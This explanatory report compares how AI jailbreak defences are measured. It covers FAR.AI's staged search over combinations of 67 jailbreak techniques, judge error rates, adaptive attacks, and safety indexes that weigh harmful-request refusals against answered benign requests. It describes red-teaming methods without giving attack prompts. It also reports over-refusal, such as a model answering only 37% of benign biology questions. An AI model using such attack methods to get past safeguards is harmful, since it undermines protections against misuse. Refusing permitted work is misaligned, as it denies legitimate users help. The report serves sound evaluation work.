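Anthropic's tests cover only its own products. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI launched a public ranking to compare companies, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, which can be combined in over 100 million ways, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. They tested whether each combination could get a model to help with harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear,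 explosives, and cyber.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Try the combination on eight requests, and continue if it works on at least half.
2. Try it on 24 other requests, and continue if it again works on at least half.
3. Try it on all 72 requests in the domain. If it works on at least 75%, it counts as a universal jailbreak.

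| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs come from the random search. For Grok 4.5, about one combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak, so a price of $58 works out at a few dollars for each combination tried. (The full calculation also corrects for jailbreaks that largely duplicate each other.)

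The $14,000 figure from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is instead a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists. If one combination in 334 were a universal jailbreak, a random search of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time, so finding none only makes it unlikely that they are more common than that. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 combinations without success, the bound would have been about ten times as high, although the models would have been no safer. The bound therefore depends as much on how long FAR.AI searched as on the safeguards.

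Even the announcement of the results by Timm and colleagues misstates one of them. It says that $58 bought an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak if it is universal in at least one domain, and even the expert combinations included none that was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The judge affects the counts too. Compared with human labels, FAR.AI's automated judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those rates applied to every combination, one that really worked on 90% of requests would get a measured rate of

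0.90 × 76.4% + 0.10 × 2.3% ≈ 69%

In biology, the judge missed 33% of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would measure only about 67%. That is below the 75% threshold, so it would not count. The judge must miss a smaller share of successes on the strongest jailbreaks, because the expert combinations included ten universal ones for the earlier Grok 4.3 in biology. But the published counts are probably too low, and a zero in biology is less reliable than a zero in cyber, where the judge missed only 11.4%. These errors are too small to explain the difference between hundreds of jailbreaks and none.

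### The attackers FAR.AI left out

FAR.AI's attacks are fixed before the test begins. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target because they cost much more to run, but acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The leaderboard therefore separates weak safeguards from strong ones but cannot rank the strong ones. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for the two leading models or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

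*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested both models with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful goals. Three judge models voted on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and attacks that adapted over repeated attempts caused most of the remaining failures.

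Anthropic's bounties ran from April to September, and FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, so FAR.AI probably faced safeguards closely related to those that Anvil broke. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks, while Anvil found three that beat the human testers' best two. These results are compatible because Anvil could adapt its attacks and because Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak is less demanding than FAR.AI's. Anthropic defines it as a template that works on several of its test questions with slight changes.

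### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on FAR.AI's leaderboard, because all the test requests are harmful. The Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026, takes over-refusal into account. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques. The index score is a mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight given to the refusals.

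The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out areas such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgment. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, which can include filters, and tests open-weight models (those that anyone can download) without filters. This is realistic, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out.

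| | FAR.AI leaderboard | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | fixed combinations of 67 techniques | public test sets and common techniques |
| Budget | turned into a cost in dollars | not part of the score |
| Failure | one attack works on 75% of a domain's requests | the model answers a harmful request |
| Weighting | one weak domain is enough | refusals count for more than harmless answers |
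| Over-refusal | no effect | lowers the score |

The weighting can change which of two models scores higher. Figures in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, show this for a test of 542 biology questions, without any attacks. SecureBio reports refusals of hazardous questions and answers to benign ones separately. The last column of the table combines them with a weight of 75% on refusals, chosen only for illustration.

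| Model and date | Hazardous questions refused | Benign questions answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, October | 99% | 37% | 84 |
| Grok 4.7, October | 88.5% | 98% | 91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November | 99% | 57% | 88 |
| Grok 4.7, November | 80% | 98% | 84.5 |

Grok 4.7 led in October and Claude Opus 5.5 led in November. The same reversal occurs for any weight on refusals between about 69% and 85%. Above that range Claude leads in both months, and below it Grok does. People can reasonably disagree about the weight, since it depends on how much harm one bad answer could do and how much a biologist loses when a model refuses to help.

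The reversal happened because the developers changed their safeguards after release. Anthropic's then blocked fewer benign questions, and xAI's blocked fewer hazardous ones. While preparing an earlier paper, SecureBio also saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rise from 46% to 74%, apparently because Google had added or tightened a filter around the model. A score reported for a model can therefore go out of date even if the model itself doesn't change.

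### Where rankings agree and where they change

Rankings from different tests agree best at the extremes, where the gap between two safeguards is so large that almost any competent attacker will reveal it. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), from the security company F5, reports that Claude Fable 5 entered F5's leaderboard at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, in line with FAR.AI's results. FAR.AI's two searches also agree with each other. The expert combinations were far more effective than the random ones, but both worked best on the same models and in the same domains. Across the ten pairings of a model (Grok or Gemini) with a domain, the rank correlation between the two searches' success rates was 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order.

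Rankings are less reliable when the scores are close. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* compares 15 models under single-message attacks and attacks that continue over several messages. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar attack success rates with a single message (2.19% and 2.74%), but the rates were 11.16% and 24.68% with several. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning rose by more than 54 percentage points, while those for three of Amazon's Nova models fell, so no constant correction could convert one kind of score into the other.

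A model's settings also affect its score. When attacks ran over several messages, their success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast was almost 45 points lower with reasoning turned on. The model could rank among the weaker or the stronger of the 15 models depending on that setting alone.

### What a fuller report would contain

The most useful addition would be a curve that shows the attack success rate at each budget, in requests, hours or dollars. The curves for two safeguards can cross. Suppose attackers with 100 requests succeed 1% of the time against safeguard A and 10% of the time against safeguard B, while attackers with 10,000 requests succeed 60% of the time against A and 15% of the time against B. Then A is better against casual users and B is better against determined ones. A company worried about casual misuse and a government worried about well-funded groups could both use these curves.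 Anthropic's count of how many requests Anvil needs gives one point on such a curve.

A developer could also publish a cross-play table, with attackers in the rows and versions of the safeguard in the columns. Anvil generally succeeds more often when a stronger Claude model runs it, so the table would show how much of a change in its success rate came from the attacker and how much from the classifiers. The table should also have a row for human testers, given the strategies that Anvil missed.

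Anthropic reruns saved attacks from a library of 79 Anvil sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that worked before. Using the library cuts an evaluation from about a day to three hours, and the versions of a classifier still rank in the same order. But because the library consists of past successes, it could miss a weakness that a new version introduces. A developer can guard against this by also training new attackers from scratch at several checkpoints, including the version it releases, and again whenever it changes a filter after release.

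A report should give each of these results alongside the share of harmless requests that the same version answers in the same domain and with the same settings. SecureBio already reports its two rates this way, so readers can decide how to weight them.

All this takes more work than a single test, and part of it requires access that only the developer has. Developers could give outside testers that access under confidentiality agreements and publish the resulting tables without the attacks.

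### The case for a single number

A table of curves is hard to write into a law or a purchasing contract. FAR.AI argues in its announcement that companies had until then described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparison with their previous model. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, for example, rest mostly on its own attacker. With a shared score, people who can't evaluate the details can still compare companies, and it is harder for a company with weak safeguards to choose a flattering test. FAR.AI suggests that governments could use its results as a condition for public contracts, or to decide which models need closer testing.

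Comparing safeguards across companies matters because attackers can choose which model to target. If Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, the attacker can try Grok 4.5 next, so the capable model with the weakest safeguards may determine how much protection the others provide.

A single score is most defensible as a minimum standard. One attacker's correctly judged successes set only a lower bound on worst-case harm, but that is enough to fail a safeguard. If random combinations of known techniques break a model for $58, stronger attackers can break it too, so the model is poorly protected whatever the true worst case is. FAR.AI treats failing its standard as proof that a model lacks defenses other companies already use, but says that passing does not make a model secure.

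Goodhart's law is also less of a problem for a minimum standard than for a ranking. Developers could train their models on FAR.AI's 67 techniques until none of the combinations worked. That would make their safeguards look better in a ranking than they are, but it would mostly achieve the aim of a minimum standard, which is that models withstand well-known attacks. FAR.AI plans to add new techniques as attackers develop them and, in later versions, attacks that adapt to the target.
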